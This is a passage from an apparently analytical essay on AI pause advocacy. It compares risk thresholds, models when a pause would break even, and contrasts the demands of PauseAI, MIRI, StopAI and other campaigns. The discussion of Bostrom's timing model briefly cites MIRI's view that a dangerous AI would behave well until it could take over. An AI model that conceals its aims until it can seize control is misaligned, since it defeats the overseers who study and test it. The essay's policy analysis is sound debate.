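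In its 1986 statement of safety goals, the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission proposed that a large release of radioactive material should happen less than once per million years of reactor operation. It also said that, for people living near a plant, the chance of being killed promptly by a reactor accident should be no more than 0.1% of their chance of dying in all other accidents combined.

These are rates per hour or per year, whereas most p(doom) estimates cover decades or have no deadline. A 5% risk of extinction spread evenly over fifty years would be about 0.1% a year, a thousand times the commission's limit for a large release, which would be a far smaller disaster. A risk that counts as moderate in arguments about AI would be enormous in either industry.

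The comparison has limits. Engineers derive their figures from component tests and long accident records, while an estimate of extinction risk is a personal judgement about something that has never happened. Early aircraft would have failed today's standard too, although early aviators mostly risked their own lives. The procedure carries over best. A manufacturer has to show that an airliner meets the standard before it can carry passengers.

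Felix De Simone, PauseAI US's organising director, said in a November 2024 Q&A thread for donors that when he lobbies Congress, he compares AI with aviation and nuclear power, which governments already regulate. He said he also presents superintelligence as a "doomsday device" that could end the world whoever builds it. The comparison with regulated technologies needs only a moderate risk. The doomsday argument is close to MIRI's argument that nobody wins the race.

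Elmore has asked for a stricter standard than either regulator's. She told WXXI that when people feared an experiment at the physics laboratory CERN would create a black hole, the laboratory got the probability down to something like 10⁻²⁶ before going ahead. She said she would like that level of certainty about AI research. A 1% chance of extinction is below the 5% in her 2024 post but about 10²⁴ times the CERN figure. She offered the 5% as ample reason to campaign for a pause, though, and never as a level of risk that companies may impose.

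### Harms short of extinction

A reader who doubts that AI will cause extinction can still have reasons to support a pause. In the thread for donors, one such reader told Elmore that they worried instead about misinformation, plagiarism, job losses and the climate, and asked what PauseAI US could offer them. Elmore replied that the group is a coalition of people who want to pause frontier training for any reason. She said that extinction is her own main fear, but that a pause would also keep the other problems from getting worse, so people with different worries need not compete. On WXXI, she pointed to harm that has already happened, saying that ChatGPT's "body count" stood at 18 and that AI had eliminated 90,000 jobs in a year, though she could not remember who had confirmed the jobs figure.

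Including lesser harms broadens the case but makes the threshold harder to interpret. Elmore's post speaks of a 5% chance of "extinction or catastrophe", and "catastrophe" could mean very different things. If it includes an event with 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage, the Forecasting Research Institute's 62% forecast is already twelve times her threshold. Few people would stop a whole technology for that reason alone, since cars kill far more people every day. A 5% threshold is plausible for extinction or the collapse of society. For smaller harms, a campaigner has to show either that they are much more likely or that they would add up to something much worse.

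### Whether libertarianism inflates p(doom)

Elmore suspects that so many people in AI safety give estimates above 90% because they are libertarians who believe new technology is almost always good and that people have a right to build it. On her account, such a person can't support a halt merely because a technology is dangerous. AI has to be a unique exception, and near-certain extinction makes it one. She had already said in a 2024 interview, The Inside View's *Holly Elmore on AI Pause Advocacy*, that people in technology think they need a "huge compelling reason" to stop a company from building what it likes.

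In her 2024 post, she answers with the example of food hygiene. A sandwich from a filthy kitchen probably won't poison anyone, yet governments regulate kitchens, and only extreme libertarians object. She argues that a person who would let companies build something merely very harmful is expressing a value, not a belief about AI. Such people could adopt "a less extreme view" of when intervention is permissible, instead of raising their p(doom) until it seems permissible.

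A commenter who had worked with the AI safety community for several years, outside the San Francisco Bay Area, did not recognise this description. In the commenter's experience, people there often say that even a 1, 5 or 10% chance of catastrophe justifies taking AI very seriously. The commenter looked briefly for anyone arguing on libertarian grounds that a 10 to 25% risk was not worth addressing, and found nobody.

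Elmore replied that a wider circle of people would include more with low estimates, but that even there she met the idea, sometimes unspoken, that only extinction could justify intervening. The commenter had cited an essay by the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz as evidence that the community does not think all technology is good, but Elmore remembered it as treating AI as an exception to a rule Mowshowitz otherwise liked. When the commenter pointed out that he had called the rule "obvious nonsense", Elmore said she had been going from memory and would take their word for it. Another commenter gave her some support, saying they had written their own post because they saw many people arguing for "a far stronger claim than necessary".

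None of this tests the theory. If Elmore is right, libertarians who want a pause should have higher estimates than other people who want one, but nobody in the exchange had figures for that. She called the idea her "headcanon", a story one believes without claiming to have proved it. There is also evidence against it. Rob Bensinger was willing to settle for estimates of 20 to 50%, so long as people see the need for a possible halt, which would be odd if he needed near-certainty to permit one. Elmore's own estimate reached 60% for reasons unrelated to libertarianism. Even if the theory were true, Yudkowsky and Soares's arguments that AI would cause extinction would still need an answer.

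Elmore also suspects the motives of people who lower their estimates of the risk. She told the Future of Life Institute podcast that after the open letter of March 2023, some safety researchers at AI companies suddenly decided the danger was smaller than they had thought. She admitted she knew only a few of them.

Her point about values does not depend on her theory about motives, since two people with the same p(doom) can still disagree about how much risk a government should tolerate. A libertarian need not require near-certainty either. Most libertarians agree that nobody may gamble with other people's lives without their consent, and a company that imposes a 5% risk of death on everyone does this.

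### Taking the risk seriously without wanting a pause

The commenter's observation also leaves Elmore to explain why taking a risk seriously should mean halting the technology. People who say that a 1% risk deserves to be taken "very seriously" may instead have in mind more research, better tests or a new law.

In *A simple argument that AI poses nontrivial danger*, Lovre sets a low threshold for acting on AI risk but stops well short of calling for a pause. Lovre argues that AI is likely to change every aspect of life faster than anything in human history, and that change on this scale is hard to steer, so the result could be disastrous for people. Lovre thinks this possibility should be enough to act on, and that debating exact values of p(doom) is a distraction. The recommended actions are to understand the technology as deeply as possible, to keep the peace and the rule of law, and to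 have governments that can respond sanely to surprises. Lovre even speculates that humanity may need many AIs, wiser than present-day people, to get through the period safely.

People who agree about the risk can still disagree about timing. *AI pause can be the best course of action*, a short forum post, argued that a pause could be right even if the baseline risk were only 5%. One commenter thought 5% was much too high, but said they would not support the pause movement yet even at that level. They imagined campaigners demanding a halt before each new GPT model and every model proving harmless, so that people would ridicule the idea of a pause by the time a dangerous system arrived. The worry is reasonable, because PauseAI itself says that current models are not an existential threat and that most of the next ones probably won't be either.

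Another proposal is to delay a pause until AI can do much of the safety research. A commenter on *AI risk timelines: 10% chance by year X should be the headline* argued that the best time to pause would be after automation had made this research perhaps ten times faster, because so few people now work on it. Someone asked in reply why the commenter was confident that AI would automate safety research before it caused a catastrophe.

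Elmore rejects any plan that depends on picking the right moment to pause. She told The Inside View that such a plan is like braking just before a cliff when nobody knows where the edge is. If researchers could tell which system would be the first dangerous one, they would already have solved much of the problem. She also doubts there will be a frightening accident that people survive. Even if there is one, she thinks campaigners who wait for it will be unprepared, because governments act slowly and movements take years to build.

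Her reply is strong against anyone who plans to stop at the last safe moment, but weaker against someone who would stop a little earlier, at the first sign of some agreed danger, and accept the chance of missing it. To persuade that person, a campaigner has to argue that a pause now would reduce the risk more than a later pause, and the size of the risk does not determine whether that is true.

### Other technologies and the cost of staying on the ground

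*On extinction risk over time and AI*, a LessWrong post, argues for a risk threshold of almost zero. Anyone willing to risk extinction for a good enough reason will keep hearing good reasons, and the risks accumulate. If each gamble carried a 5% risk, humanity's chance of surviving twenty would be 0.95²⁰, or about 36%, and its chance of surviving a hundred would be 0.6%. The post compares this to playing a hundred rounds of Russian roulette for a million dollars a round, and concludes that people must refuse now because otherwise they could keep putting it off forever. It allows two exceptions, for AI that lowers the total risk of extinction and for cases where the alternative is worse than extinction.

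A commenter answered that a safe superintelligence might protect humanity from later dangers, so building one successfully could end the series of gambles rather than add to it. The commenter concluded that whether to take the risk is "all about the alternatives". They still favoured working towards a long pause, because they thought humanity was very unlikely to go extinct from any cause other than AI for many decades.

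A low threshold, applied consistently, could stop much more than AI if it covers catastrophe as well as extinction. Hardly any other technology carries a credible extinction risk as high as 5%, so a threshold limited to extinction would stop very little else. Under the broader threshold, someone who thought that burning fossil fuels had a 5% chance of wrecking civilisation would have to demand an immediate end to it. Even most people who fear climate change that much want to phase out fossil fuels over decades, because stopping overnight would also cause a catastrophe. They are weighing the danger of continuing against the harm of stopping, and a fixed threshold leaves out the second.

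Elmore would probably accept the rule applying to some other technologies. When a WXXI listener asked whether anyone had ever passed laws against something before it did harm, Elmore named human cloning, which people know how to do and have agreed not to. But most people lost nothing by giving up cloning. Many expect superintelligence to cure diseases and make everyone richer, and giving up even a small chance of that would be a great loss.

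The plane comparison has the same weakness. PauseAI invites its reader on a test flight, which anyone can safely decline. If the plane were instead the last one off an island with an erupting volcano, boarding might be worth a 14% chance of crashing, depending on how likely the people who stay behind are to die.

Elmore accepts this logic. She told Docker that if aliens were certain to arrive in a year and kill everyone, a mad dash for superintelligence might be worth it, but she denies that humanity is in that position. When he suggested that a century-long pause might leave people without AI's help against pandemics or climate change, she answered that rushing was much more dangerous. She doubted that climate change could kill everyone, and thought that the pandemic most likely to do so would be one that AI had helped to create. Her low threshold therefore depends on her view that little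 would be lost by waiting. People who expect more from superintelligence, or who fear more from a world without it, have reason to set a higher threshold.

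## How large a risk would justify the cost of a pause

Two people who agree about the baseline risk can still disagree about a pause if one thinks it would make AI safer and the other thinks it would only delay the same risk. Lukas Gloor argued in *AI pause can be the best course of action* that this disagreement deserves more attention than the size of the risk. If a five-year pause would cut the risk from 5% to 4%, Gloor considers it clearly good, even though advanced AI could have saved some of the people who would die in those five years.

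In June 2024 he estimated the baseline risk at 70%, so his own case for a pause did not depend on the low figure. He chose it to answer people who think a pause makes sense only if the risk is above 50%. The same reasoning can count against a pause if waiting would not reduce the risk, for example if it were 70% now and still 70% five years later.

Gloor does not explain why one percentage point is worth five years of delay. Comparing the lives at stake on each side is a simple way to check whether it is.

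### A break-even rule for people alive today

Assume that only people now alive count, and that every death is equally bad. The world has about 8 billion people, and about 60 million of them die each year, or 0.75%. A pause of T years delays whatever AI would do for medicine by T years. It therefore costs 60 million × T × f lives, where f is the share of those deaths that AI would have prevented. Cutting the risk of extinction by one percentage point saves 80 million lives on average. The gains and losses balance when:

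reduction in risk needed, in percentage points = 0.75 × T × f

The population figures are rounded but accurate enough. Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, puts deaths from all causes at 170,000 a day, or about 62 million a year. That is 0.76% of a world population of about 8.2 billion.

To be justified, a five-year pause must therefore cut the risk by at least 3.75 points if AI would have prevented every death, or by at least 0.375 points if it would have prevented a tenth of them. Gloor's pause cuts the risk by one point, so it is justified only if AI would have prevented fewer than about 27% of the deaths.

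The value of f is hard to judge. If AI would have produced a cure for cancer in 2040 and a pause delays it to 2045, the deaths that count are those of cancer patients between those dates, not deaths during the pause itself. Slow clinical trials do not make this loss smaller, since they delay the cure equally with or without a pause. But f is lower if ordinary research would find the cure anyway, perhaps with the help of existing AI systems, which stay in use during a pause.

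The table shows how much of the baseline risk a five-year pause has to remove to break even.

| Baseline risk | If AI would have prevented every death (f = 1) | If AI would have prevented a tenth (f = 0.1) |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | More than all of it | 19% |
| 5% | 75% | 7.5% |
| 10% | 37.5% | 3.8% |
| 50% | 7.5% | 0.8% |
| 95% | 3.9% | 0.4% |

The near-certainty case gets most of its strength from how little a pause would have to achieve. With f at 1, to justify a five-year pause, someone who puts the risk at 10% has to believe it would remove over a third of the danger, while for someone who puts the risk at 95% the figure is about 4%.

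The gap is wider than that, because people must survive to benefit from AI's cures. At a baseline risk of 95%, there is only a 5% chance that they survive, so f can't be higher than 0.05, and the pause needs to cut the risk by only about 0.19 percentage points. At a baseline of 10%, f can be as high as 0.9, and the pause may still need to cut the risk by 3.4 percentage points.

Nobody has measured how much safer a five-year pause would make AI. If safety research removed 10% of the remaining risk each year, five years would remove about 41% of it. That would lower a 10% risk by 4.1 percentage points, just enough to justify the pause even if AI would have prevented every death during it (f = 1). It would lower a 5% risk by only 2 points, which is enough if AI would have prevented no more than about 55% of deaths. If research removed only 1% of the remaining risk each year, five years would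 lower a 10% risk by half a point but a 95% risk by 4.7 points. People who think extinction is almost certain usually expect alignment research to be slow, but at that level of risk even slow research would save many lives in expectation.

The rule also limits how long a justified pause can last. If f is 1, even a pause that completely removed a 10% risk would, after about 13 years, lead to more deaths than it prevented. For a 2% risk, the limit is under three years. Someone who accepts the moderate-risk case, cares only about people now alive and expects AI to cure nearly everything therefore has no reason to support an indefinite halt.

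### What the rule leaves out

Most people who die in a given year are old, whereas extinction would kill children too. Suppose a cure would give the average person it saves ten more years of life, while extinction would take 40 years from the average person. Each death from extinction then counts four times as much as a death that AI could have prevented. The reduction in extinction risk needed to justify a five-year pause falls from 3.75 percentage points to about 0.94, and Gloor's pause meets that threshold even if f is 1.

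If superintelligence could make old people young again and let them live for centuries, an 80-year-old who died just before the cure would lose as much life as a 20-year-old. The reduction needed would then go back up to 3.75 points.

AI could also do good or harm without affecting how many people die. A pause would postpone economic growth, which counts against it. But it would also postpone any mass unemployment or AI-aided tyranny, and might give governments time to prevent them. One reader of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* thought the most likely failure was that powerful people would align AI to themselves and keep everyone else in permanent servitude. A pause that made this less likely would have a benefit the rule leaves out.

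The largest omission is future generations, who would never live if humanity went extinct but would lose very little from a five-year delay. A five-year pause needs to cut the risk by only 1.9 points if all future people together count as much as everyone alive today, and by 0.34 points if they count ten times as much. With f at 1, Gloor's pause passes once future people together count about three times as much as the living.

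People disagree about how much the public cares about humanity's future. In the forum discussion of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, one reader cited a survey by Schubert and colleagues in which people who were asked a plain question did not find human extinction uniquely bad. The reader also pointed to falling birth rates and to how little governments sacrifice for the climate. Another replied that almost any politician would be appalled if everyone became infertile, even if everyone now alive could still expect a happy life. Both may be right, because people can care less about humanity's future than about their own families and still give it enough weight to change the result.

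### Barnett's challenge to the case for delay

Matthew Barnett, an AI researcher who is sceptical of pausing, has argued that the standard case for delaying AI rests on non-utilitarian assumptions. A utilitarian who counts everyone's welfare equally, now and in the future, would normally give enormous weight to preventing extinction. But while an asteroid that killed everyone might leave the future empty, AIs that replaced humanity might have good lives of their own and spread through the universe. On his view, people who want the future to belong to humans in particular have a reason to delay AI, but that reason isn't utilitarian.

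That argument depends on AIs being able to have good lives, and nobody knows whether they can. In an exchange with a commenter, Barnett gave another argument for people who care only about those now alive. He supposed that AI carried a 2% risk of existential catastrophe and that a ten-year pause would halve it, an assumption he considered optimistic. If about 68 million people died each year during the pause, it would lead to about 680 million deaths that AI could have prevented. That is 8.3% of the world's population, while the risk of catastrophe would fall by one percentage point. He added that a two-year pause would not be justified either, even if it also halved the risk.

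The break-even rule supports Barnett's conclusion on these inputs, since it requires 7.5 points for a ten-year pause and 1.5 points for a two-year pause. But the result depends heavily on his assumption that AI would have prevented all the deaths. If AI would have prevented a tenth of them, the ten-year pause would lead to 68 million deaths and save about 80 million lives.

The commenter agreed that someone who gives future lives no value, and expects a pause to lower the risk by less than about one percentage point a year, should oppose a pause on utilitarian grounds. But the commenter expected a notably larger reduction, and said that Barnett had mistaken a figure meant as a lower bound for an actual estimate. They also thought a true pause was almost impossible to achieve.

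The commenter, who was in their mid-twenties, then considered only their own interests and thought they would lose little by waiting. Barnett answered that a 25-year-old American man has a 4.3% chance of dying before 45, which was close to his own estimate of the chance that AI would kill him in that time. He also asked whether the commenter had any elderly relatives.

When the commenter appealed to the ordinary belief that human extinction would be terrible, Barnett replied with a thought experiment about two futures. In the first, everyone alive enjoys a hundred years of utopia and then dies painlessly, and intelligent aliens settle the Earth. In the second, everyone alive has two hellish years and a painful death, and new humans replace them. Barnett suspects that most people would choose the first, even though humanity goes extinct. They probably would, but the second would require them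 to give up a century of happiness for the sake of the species, and a five-year pause would require far less of a sacrifice.

### Jones on growth and extinction

In *The A.I. Dilemma*, the economist Charles Jones (2023) considers gains in wealth before gains in medicine. He imagines an AI that makes consumption grow by 10% a year, compared with about 2% a year in the United States over the past 150 years. Each year of using it also carries a fixed risk of human extinction. Society has to decide how many years to run it before switching it off for good.

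His answer depends on how much people value being alive compared with what they consume. In the United States, a year of life is worth about $250,000 and the average person consumes about $40,000 a year, so a year of life is worth about six years' consumption. Society should keep running the AI as long as this ratio is lower than the growth rate divided by the yearly risk. With growth of 10% a year and a yearly risk of 1%, the limit is 10, so society should start. With a risk of 2%, the limit is 5, and since the ratio is already 6, society should stop at once. The dividing line is a risk of about 1.7% a year (10 ÷ 6).

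If society does start, the ratio rises as people get richer, because they have more to live for and less use for extra money. How fast it rises depends on a number called γ (gamma), which measures how quickly extra consumption loses its value. When γ is 1, every doubling of consumption adds the same amount of wellbeing. When γ is 2 or more, wellbeing has a ceiling that no amount of wealth can lift. Jones obtains these results for a risk of 1% a year:

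| Value of γ | Years of running the AI | Consumption at the end | Total risk of extinction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40 | 55 times today's | 33% |
| 2 | 4.5 | 1.57 times today's | 4% |
| 3 | 2.4 | 1.27 times today's | 2% |

The same AI can justify accepting a one-in-three chance of extinction or only a one-in-fifty chance, depending on how much wellbeing people gain from being very rich. With γ at 2 or more, the acceptable risk in the model stays low even if AI makes consumption infinite, because infinite consumption adds only limited wellbeing. People with low incomes have more to gain from growth, so they should be willing to take larger risks than the rich.

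Jones says his yearly risks are "completely made up" and that he wants to show which considerations matter. His results do not give a general limit on acceptable risk. A society with γ = 2 accepts a total risk of 4% when each year of growth carries a 1% risk, but accepts none when each year carries a 2% risk.

Higher values of γ favor caution, but he finds one major exception. If AI also helps people live longer, society may reasonably accept a large risk of extinction even at those values. Extra money matters less as people get richer, but extra years of life do not lose their value in the same way. Longer life is also the benefit that the break-even rule measures, so the medical argument against a pause is stronger than the economic one.

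The number of people, present or future, does not change the simple model's result. Future people would enjoy the extra wealth if AI went well and would never exist if it went badly, so counting more of them raises the expected gain and the expected loss in the same proportion. This result assumes that the choice is between using AI and giving up its further benefits forever. With a temporary pause, future people would lose only a few years of growth.

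The simple model also assumes that waiting never makes AI safer, which rules out the main reason for a pause. Houlden (2024), in *‘The AI Dilemma: Growth vs Existential Risk’: An Extension for EAs*, allowed for safety progress during a pause. His original table of the best pause lengths contained a coding error. When he corrected it in August 2025, he found that some combinations of assumptions do make a pause worthwhile.

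### Bostrom on the best time to launch

Nick Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence* did much to make AI risk a serious subject, so his 2026 paper surprised some readers. In it, he considers only people now alive and compares building superintelligence to risky surgery for a condition that would otherwise be fatal. On this view, Russian roulette is the wrong comparison because a person can stay safe by refusing to play, whereas refusing the surgery means dying of the disease.

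Bostrom starts with a choice between launching superintelligence now and never launching it. Without it, he assumes, people have 40 more years to live on average. With it, medicine could keep everyone as healthy as a 20-year-old, and at that death rate the average life would last about 1,400 years. Launching raises life expectancy if

(1 − risk) × 1,400 > 40

which is true for any risk below about 97%. MIRI's estimate of "upward of 90%" is therefore not necessarily high enough to rule out a launch. The limit is very sensitive to the medical assumption, however. If superintelligence added only 20 years, it would fall to 33%.

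Few people would bet their lives on these terms. Bostrom notes that most would refuse a coin toss that either doubled their remaining lifespan or killed them at once. The comparison with never launching also leaves out the option of launching later, which is the one that matters for a pause. His next model includes that option and assumes that safety research removes a fixed percentage of the remaining risk each year, while people go on dying. The table gives some of the model's optimal waiting times, from *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*.

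| Share of the remaining risk removed each year | Initial risk 5% | Initial risk 20% | Initial risk 50% | Initial risk 95% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Launch now | Launch now | Launch now | Launch now |
| 1% | Launch now | Launch now | Launch now | 31 years |
| 10% | Launch now | 8 months | 9.4 years | 15.5 years |
| 50% | 7 months | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.8 years |

The paper gives 14.3 years instead of 31, but a reader who rebuilt the model found that 14.3 was a misprint. The wait is longest when the risk is high and research makes slow but useful progress, because the danger is soon over if research is fast, and waiting is pointless if research achieves nothing.

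In Bostrom's model, launching at once is best at a 5% risk, unless safety research is very fast. This result, which seems to defeat the moderate-risk case, depends on an unrealistic death rate. To give people 40 more years on average, Bostrom assumes that everyone has the same 2.5% chance of dying each year. But most people die late in life, and only about 0.75% of the population dies each year.

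The difference between his death rate and the actual one is large enough to change the best time to launch in his model. Roughly, waiting another year is worthwhile if it lowers the risk by more than the yearly death rate multiplied by the chance that a launch now would succeed. If the initial risk is 10% and research removes a tenth of it each year, the first year of waiting lowers the risk by about 1 point. With his death rate, the reduction would have to be about 2.25 points, so launching at once is best. With the actual death rate, it needs to be only about 0.7 points, and the best wait is nearly five years. At an initial risk of 20%, using the actual death rate raises the best wait from eight months to about eleven years. At 5%, launching at once is still best. In practice, the waits would be somewhat shorter, because death rates will rise as today's population ages.

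Bostrom also finds that the best wait usually gets longer if people value each further year 3% less than the one before, because the centuries they might gain then count for less. The best wait gets shorter if life after superintelligence is twice as good as life now. He adds that old, sick and poor people have the most to gain from an early launch, so a society that gives priority to the worst off should wait less.

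His most detailed model supports a short pause late in development. He expects safety research to go fastest when researchers can study a finished AGI that they have not yet released. In one version, AGI is five years away by default and the initial risk is 20%. The best plan is then to build AGI immediately, spend about 16 months making it safe, and launch it almost four years ahead of schedule. He calls this "swift to harbor, slow to berth". It is close to the opposite of what pause campaigners want, and it assumes that people can safely study an AGI before they release it. If MIRI is right that a dangerous AI would behave well until it could take over, those 16 months might achieve very little.

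The replies were mostly hostile. In *Full speed ahead*, Häggström read the paper as an argument for speeding up AI, a position he finds "abhorrent" in present circumstances. He is 58 and fears that AI will kill him before he reaches 65.

Jan Kulveit commented on the forum that ordinary people care about the length and quality of their own lives but also want their children to live happily and the world not to end. Another reader said that Bostrom's reasoning would have led earlier generations to gamble humanity's survival on tiny chances of immortality. Bostrom replied that he does not endorse counting only existing people as a complete moral view. He considers it one reasonable part of a larger view and thinks it worth studying separately.

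Another critic pointed out that the simple model treats a 97% chance of killing everybody the same as certainly killing 97% of people so that the other 3% can live for 1,400 years. Bostrom answered that 97% is only the point where life expectancy stops rising, not an acceptable level of risk. He also thought that killing people by lottery might be morally different from letting technology advance.

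The reader who found the misprint tested what happens if people would give up some of their own life expectancy for future generations. With a 20% risk and research that removes a tenth of it each year, people who care only about their own life expectancy should wait eight months. People who would give up a tenth of it, leaving them with about 1,008 years instead of 1,120, should wait eleven years. With the same sacrifice, the wait was at least four years in every case in the first timing table of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, so a fairly small concern for future people was enough to remove every recommendation to launch immediately.

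### When a pause could raise the risk

All these calculations assume that a pause would not raise the risk. Bostrom lists many ways it could. Companies might stop training new systems while chips and algorithms kept improving. When the pause ended, developers could use all of that stockpiled computing power (an "overhang") at once, and AI might advance too quickly for anyone to keep it safe. A pause might also stop careful developers while secret projects, armed forces or less cooperative countries carried on. And if a pause came too early and seemed pointless, people might refuse to pause again when it mattered.

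A less careful developer could be dangerous even if it wanted to survive. Binder (2021), in *A simple model of AGI deployment risk*, found that humanity as a whole could rationally accept a risk of a few per cent. People who value only their own survival should accept even larger risks, because they do not count the loss to future generations. A pause that gives such people the lead could be worse than no pause.

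One reader called most of the list a set of straw men. The reader argued that a real pause would also halt progress in chips and algorithms and would last until there was a consensus on safety. If projects carried on in secret, the pause would simply have failed. This is a fair reply to anyone who thinks a well-made treaty would be harmful. But campaigners can't guarantee one, so they have to consider how likely their campaign is to produce a bad version. Gloor suggests judging the best version that people could realistically get by asking for the most sensible policy, rather than one that makes no attempt to limit side effects.

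The design of a pause affects which failures are likely. Bostrom thinks a leading company could slow down alone with fairly few side effects, but only until its rivals caught up, which at present might take a few months. A national moratorium could last longer, but might exempt the armed forces. A strict worldwide treaty would leave careless developers nowhere to relocate, but could become a permanent ban or a system of global surveillance. He sees more promise in a limited agreement between the United States and China to suspend large training runs for a fixed time, with inspectors to check that the main data centres are idle.

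The danger of a backfire matters much more to someone who thinks the risk of extinction is low. Suppose a pause is equally likely to halve that risk or to backfire and halve humanity's chance of survival. Overall, the pause would raise a 10% risk of extinction to 30%, but lower a 90% risk to 70%.

- At a baseline risk of 10%, success lowers the risk to 5% and a backfire raises it to 55%. The average is 30%, so the pause has tripled the danger.
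- At a baseline risk of 90%, success lowers the risk to 45% and a backfire raises it to 95%. The average is 70%, so the same pause has tripled humanity's chance of survival, from 10% to 30%.

Someone who puts the risk of doom at 10% should be at least 90% confident that this pause will work before supporting it, while someone who puts the risk at 90% needs to be only 10% confident. Both thresholds would be higher if they also counted the downsides of delay. Real backfires may be much milder. An overhang might add only two percentage points to the risk, but that would still offset the benefit of a success that lowered a 10% risk by two points.

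Someone who puts the risk of doom at 90% therefore has reason to accept measures that could turn out very well or very badly. Yudkowsky's willingness to bomb a rogue data centre despite some danger of nuclear war makes more sense if almost everyone is going to die anyway. Someone who gives humanity a 90% chance of survival has far more to lose from a war. That person can still support a pause, but has to care more about how it works, and might insist on inspections or on rivals stopping at the same time.

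## What campaigners demand under each argument

The terms campaigners demand for a pause only partly match their reasons for wanting one. If the reasons determined the terms, campaigners who expect superintelligence to kill everyone would want a treaty that imposes a ban until researchers have solved alignment, with enforcement strong enough to stop every country. Those who put the risk at 10% would want the pause to end when the risk falls below a stated level, and would worry more about the harm that strict enforcement could do.

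### Eight demands compared

The mildest demand is in the Future of Life Institute's *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023), the open letter that Yudkowsky refused to sign. The most detailed is in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a full draft treaty by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues on MIRI's governance team.

The Statement on Superintelligence was published in October 2025, and its signatories include Geoffrey Hinton and the economist Daron Acemoglu. EA Crux Project's *Pause Advocacy* quotes its text, which calls for a prohibition until there is "broad scientific consensus" on safety and "strong public buy-in". Stop the AI Race, which held marches in San Francisco in March and July 2026, wants the head of every major AI company to promise publicly to pause frontier development if every other major lab "credibly does the same".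 Sloan (2026) quotes this wording in *Report from the march to Stop the AI Race* and admires its elegance.

| Campaign | What stops | For how long | Enforcement | What would allow a restart |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 open letter | Training systems more powerful than GPT-4 | At least six months | Appeal to the companies | The end of the period, after work on shared safety rules and outside oversight |
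| PauseAI | Training general systems beyond about GPT-4's level (2024 version) | Until safe, or forever if alignment is unsolvable | Treaty, international agency, chip tracking, inspections | Guaranteed safety and democratic control |
| PauseAI US | Frontier development | Until it is safe to proceed | International treaty | Scientific consensus that the next step is safe, and democratic agreement |
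| MIRI | Large training runs, and research that leads towards superintelligence | Possibly decades | Inspections, sanctions and, as a last resort, force | Proven alignment methods, expert consensus and controls on misuse |
| StopAI | Artificial general intelligence and superintelligence | Permanently | International ban | Nothing |
| ControlAI | Superintelligence | No end date | International prohibition | None stated |
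| Statement on Superintelligence | Superintelligence | Until its conditions hold | Prohibition, with no method given | Scientific consensus on safety and control, and public buy-in |
| Stop the AI Race | Frontier development at every major lab | No end date | Public promises, checked by independent auditors | None stated |

MIRI's limit on training is stricter than PauseAI's. PauseAI's proposal (2024) covers any general system that takes more than 10²⁵ computing operations to train, has more than a trillion parameters, or seems likely to exceed GPT-4's abilities. MIRI would prohibit training above 10²⁴ operations. MIRI's *Summary* (2026) puts GPT-4 above 10²⁵, along with about 30 other models by 2025. MIRI would let people keep using those models but not train replacements on the same scale. Even a training run with a hundredth of MIRI's limit would need approval from American and Chinese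 inspectors.

A fixed limit on computation gets weaker as training methods improve. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computation needed to reach a given level of ability falls by a factor of three each year. At that rate, a developer four years from now could stay within the limit and build a system that would require 81 times the limit today. MIRI proposes stopping the research that produces such improvements, while allowing work on narrow tools such as medical diagnosis and self-driving cars. PauseAI would consider limiting both the publication of new training methods and progress in chips.

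ControlAI and the Statement call for prohibiting only superintelligence, so read literally, they would let companies keep training better systems until one was about to become superintelligent. But nobody knows which training run would produce such a system, so a government that took the prohibition seriously would have to stop companies earlier, and might end up with something close to PauseAI's proposal. A government that did not take it seriously could let training continue for years while claiming to comply.

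### How far the argument predicts the demand

The near-certainty argument seems to shape MIRI's treaty most in its enforcement rules. Countries would have to move any cluster of more than 16 top-end AI chips, roughly what a well-funded university lab owns, into monitored buildings. Inspectors could visit at short notice. If a country or company tried to build superintelligence anyway, members could respond with sanctions, then cyberattacks, and finally a targeted military strike, which the treaty's governing council would review afterwards. PauseAI's proposal includes inspections and chip tracking but no provision for force.

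Yet Scher and colleagues do not base the case for this treaty on near-certain doom. They mention the book's argument, note that many experts put the risk of extinction at around 10%, and argue that even 10% is unacceptable. They say only that alignment looks hard enough for success to be "far from guaranteed", and they consider this sufficient for their policy. MIRI has also published a draft treaty based on the stronger claim. The preamble to *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, a companion to *If Anyone Builds It*, expresses alarm that superintelligence "would lead to the deaths of all people".

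A 10% risk is a better reason to sign such a treaty than to keep it in force for decades. Under the break-even rule for people now alive, even a halt that removed all of that risk might be worthwhile for only about 13 years. Scher and colleagues accept that five years might reduce the risk substantially, but they want leaders to prepare for a much longer halt because nobody knows how hard alignment is. Leaders could still end the halt early. A government that accepted only the 10% figure could reasonably sign and then press for an early end, unless it gave a lot of weight to future generations.

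PauseAI US cites a moderate risk but makes much the same demand as MIRI. In its mission statement, the group gives a 1-in-6 chance of extinction, taken from surveys of AI researchers, and asks for a pause "until it is safe to proceed". Holly Elmore told Shapira that her group and MIRI both want an international treaty: "Our highest goal is the same." She added that both think there might one day be a way to build superintelligence that benefits people. Hinton's support for the Statement is further evidence that demands don't closely track risk estimates, since he has put the risk at 10–20% and still signed a call for prohibition.

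People with very high estimates of the risk also support mild demands. *Michaël Trazzi's Quick takes* (Trazzi, 2026) listed Nate Soares in the coalition for the March demonstration, although its demand would let each company continue until all its rivals agreed to stop. Soares may see a promise from the companies as a step towards a treaty. PauseAI uses the same tactic. At a London march in February 2026, more than 300 people called on chief executives to publicly support a pause, which PauseAI (2026) described as a first step towards binding international regulation.

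The link between argument and demand is clearest for StopAI, which demands a permanent ban because it believes the control problem can't be solved. The other groups' demands seem to depend less on the exact risk than on their shared beliefs that nobody yet knows how to make superintelligence safe and that no company or country can stop the race alone. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States paused by itself, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months.

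Campaigners also choose a demand for practical reasons. In *Existential AI safety needs an effective social movement. PauseAI is building it*, da Rui and Fournes, writing for PauseAI, call the pause "an instrument, not our end goal" and say they would back a better way to prevent catastrophe if one emerged. They think a movement can't rally behind a carefully hedged set of policies and needs one clear demand. PauseAI has since become firmer about requiring international agreement. In its 2024 proposal, it said that individual countries, especially the United States, "can and should" act right now, even though only a global pause could last. Da Rui and Fournes now say that PauseAI asks for a binding treaty and "never a unilateral pause".

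### What would allow a restart

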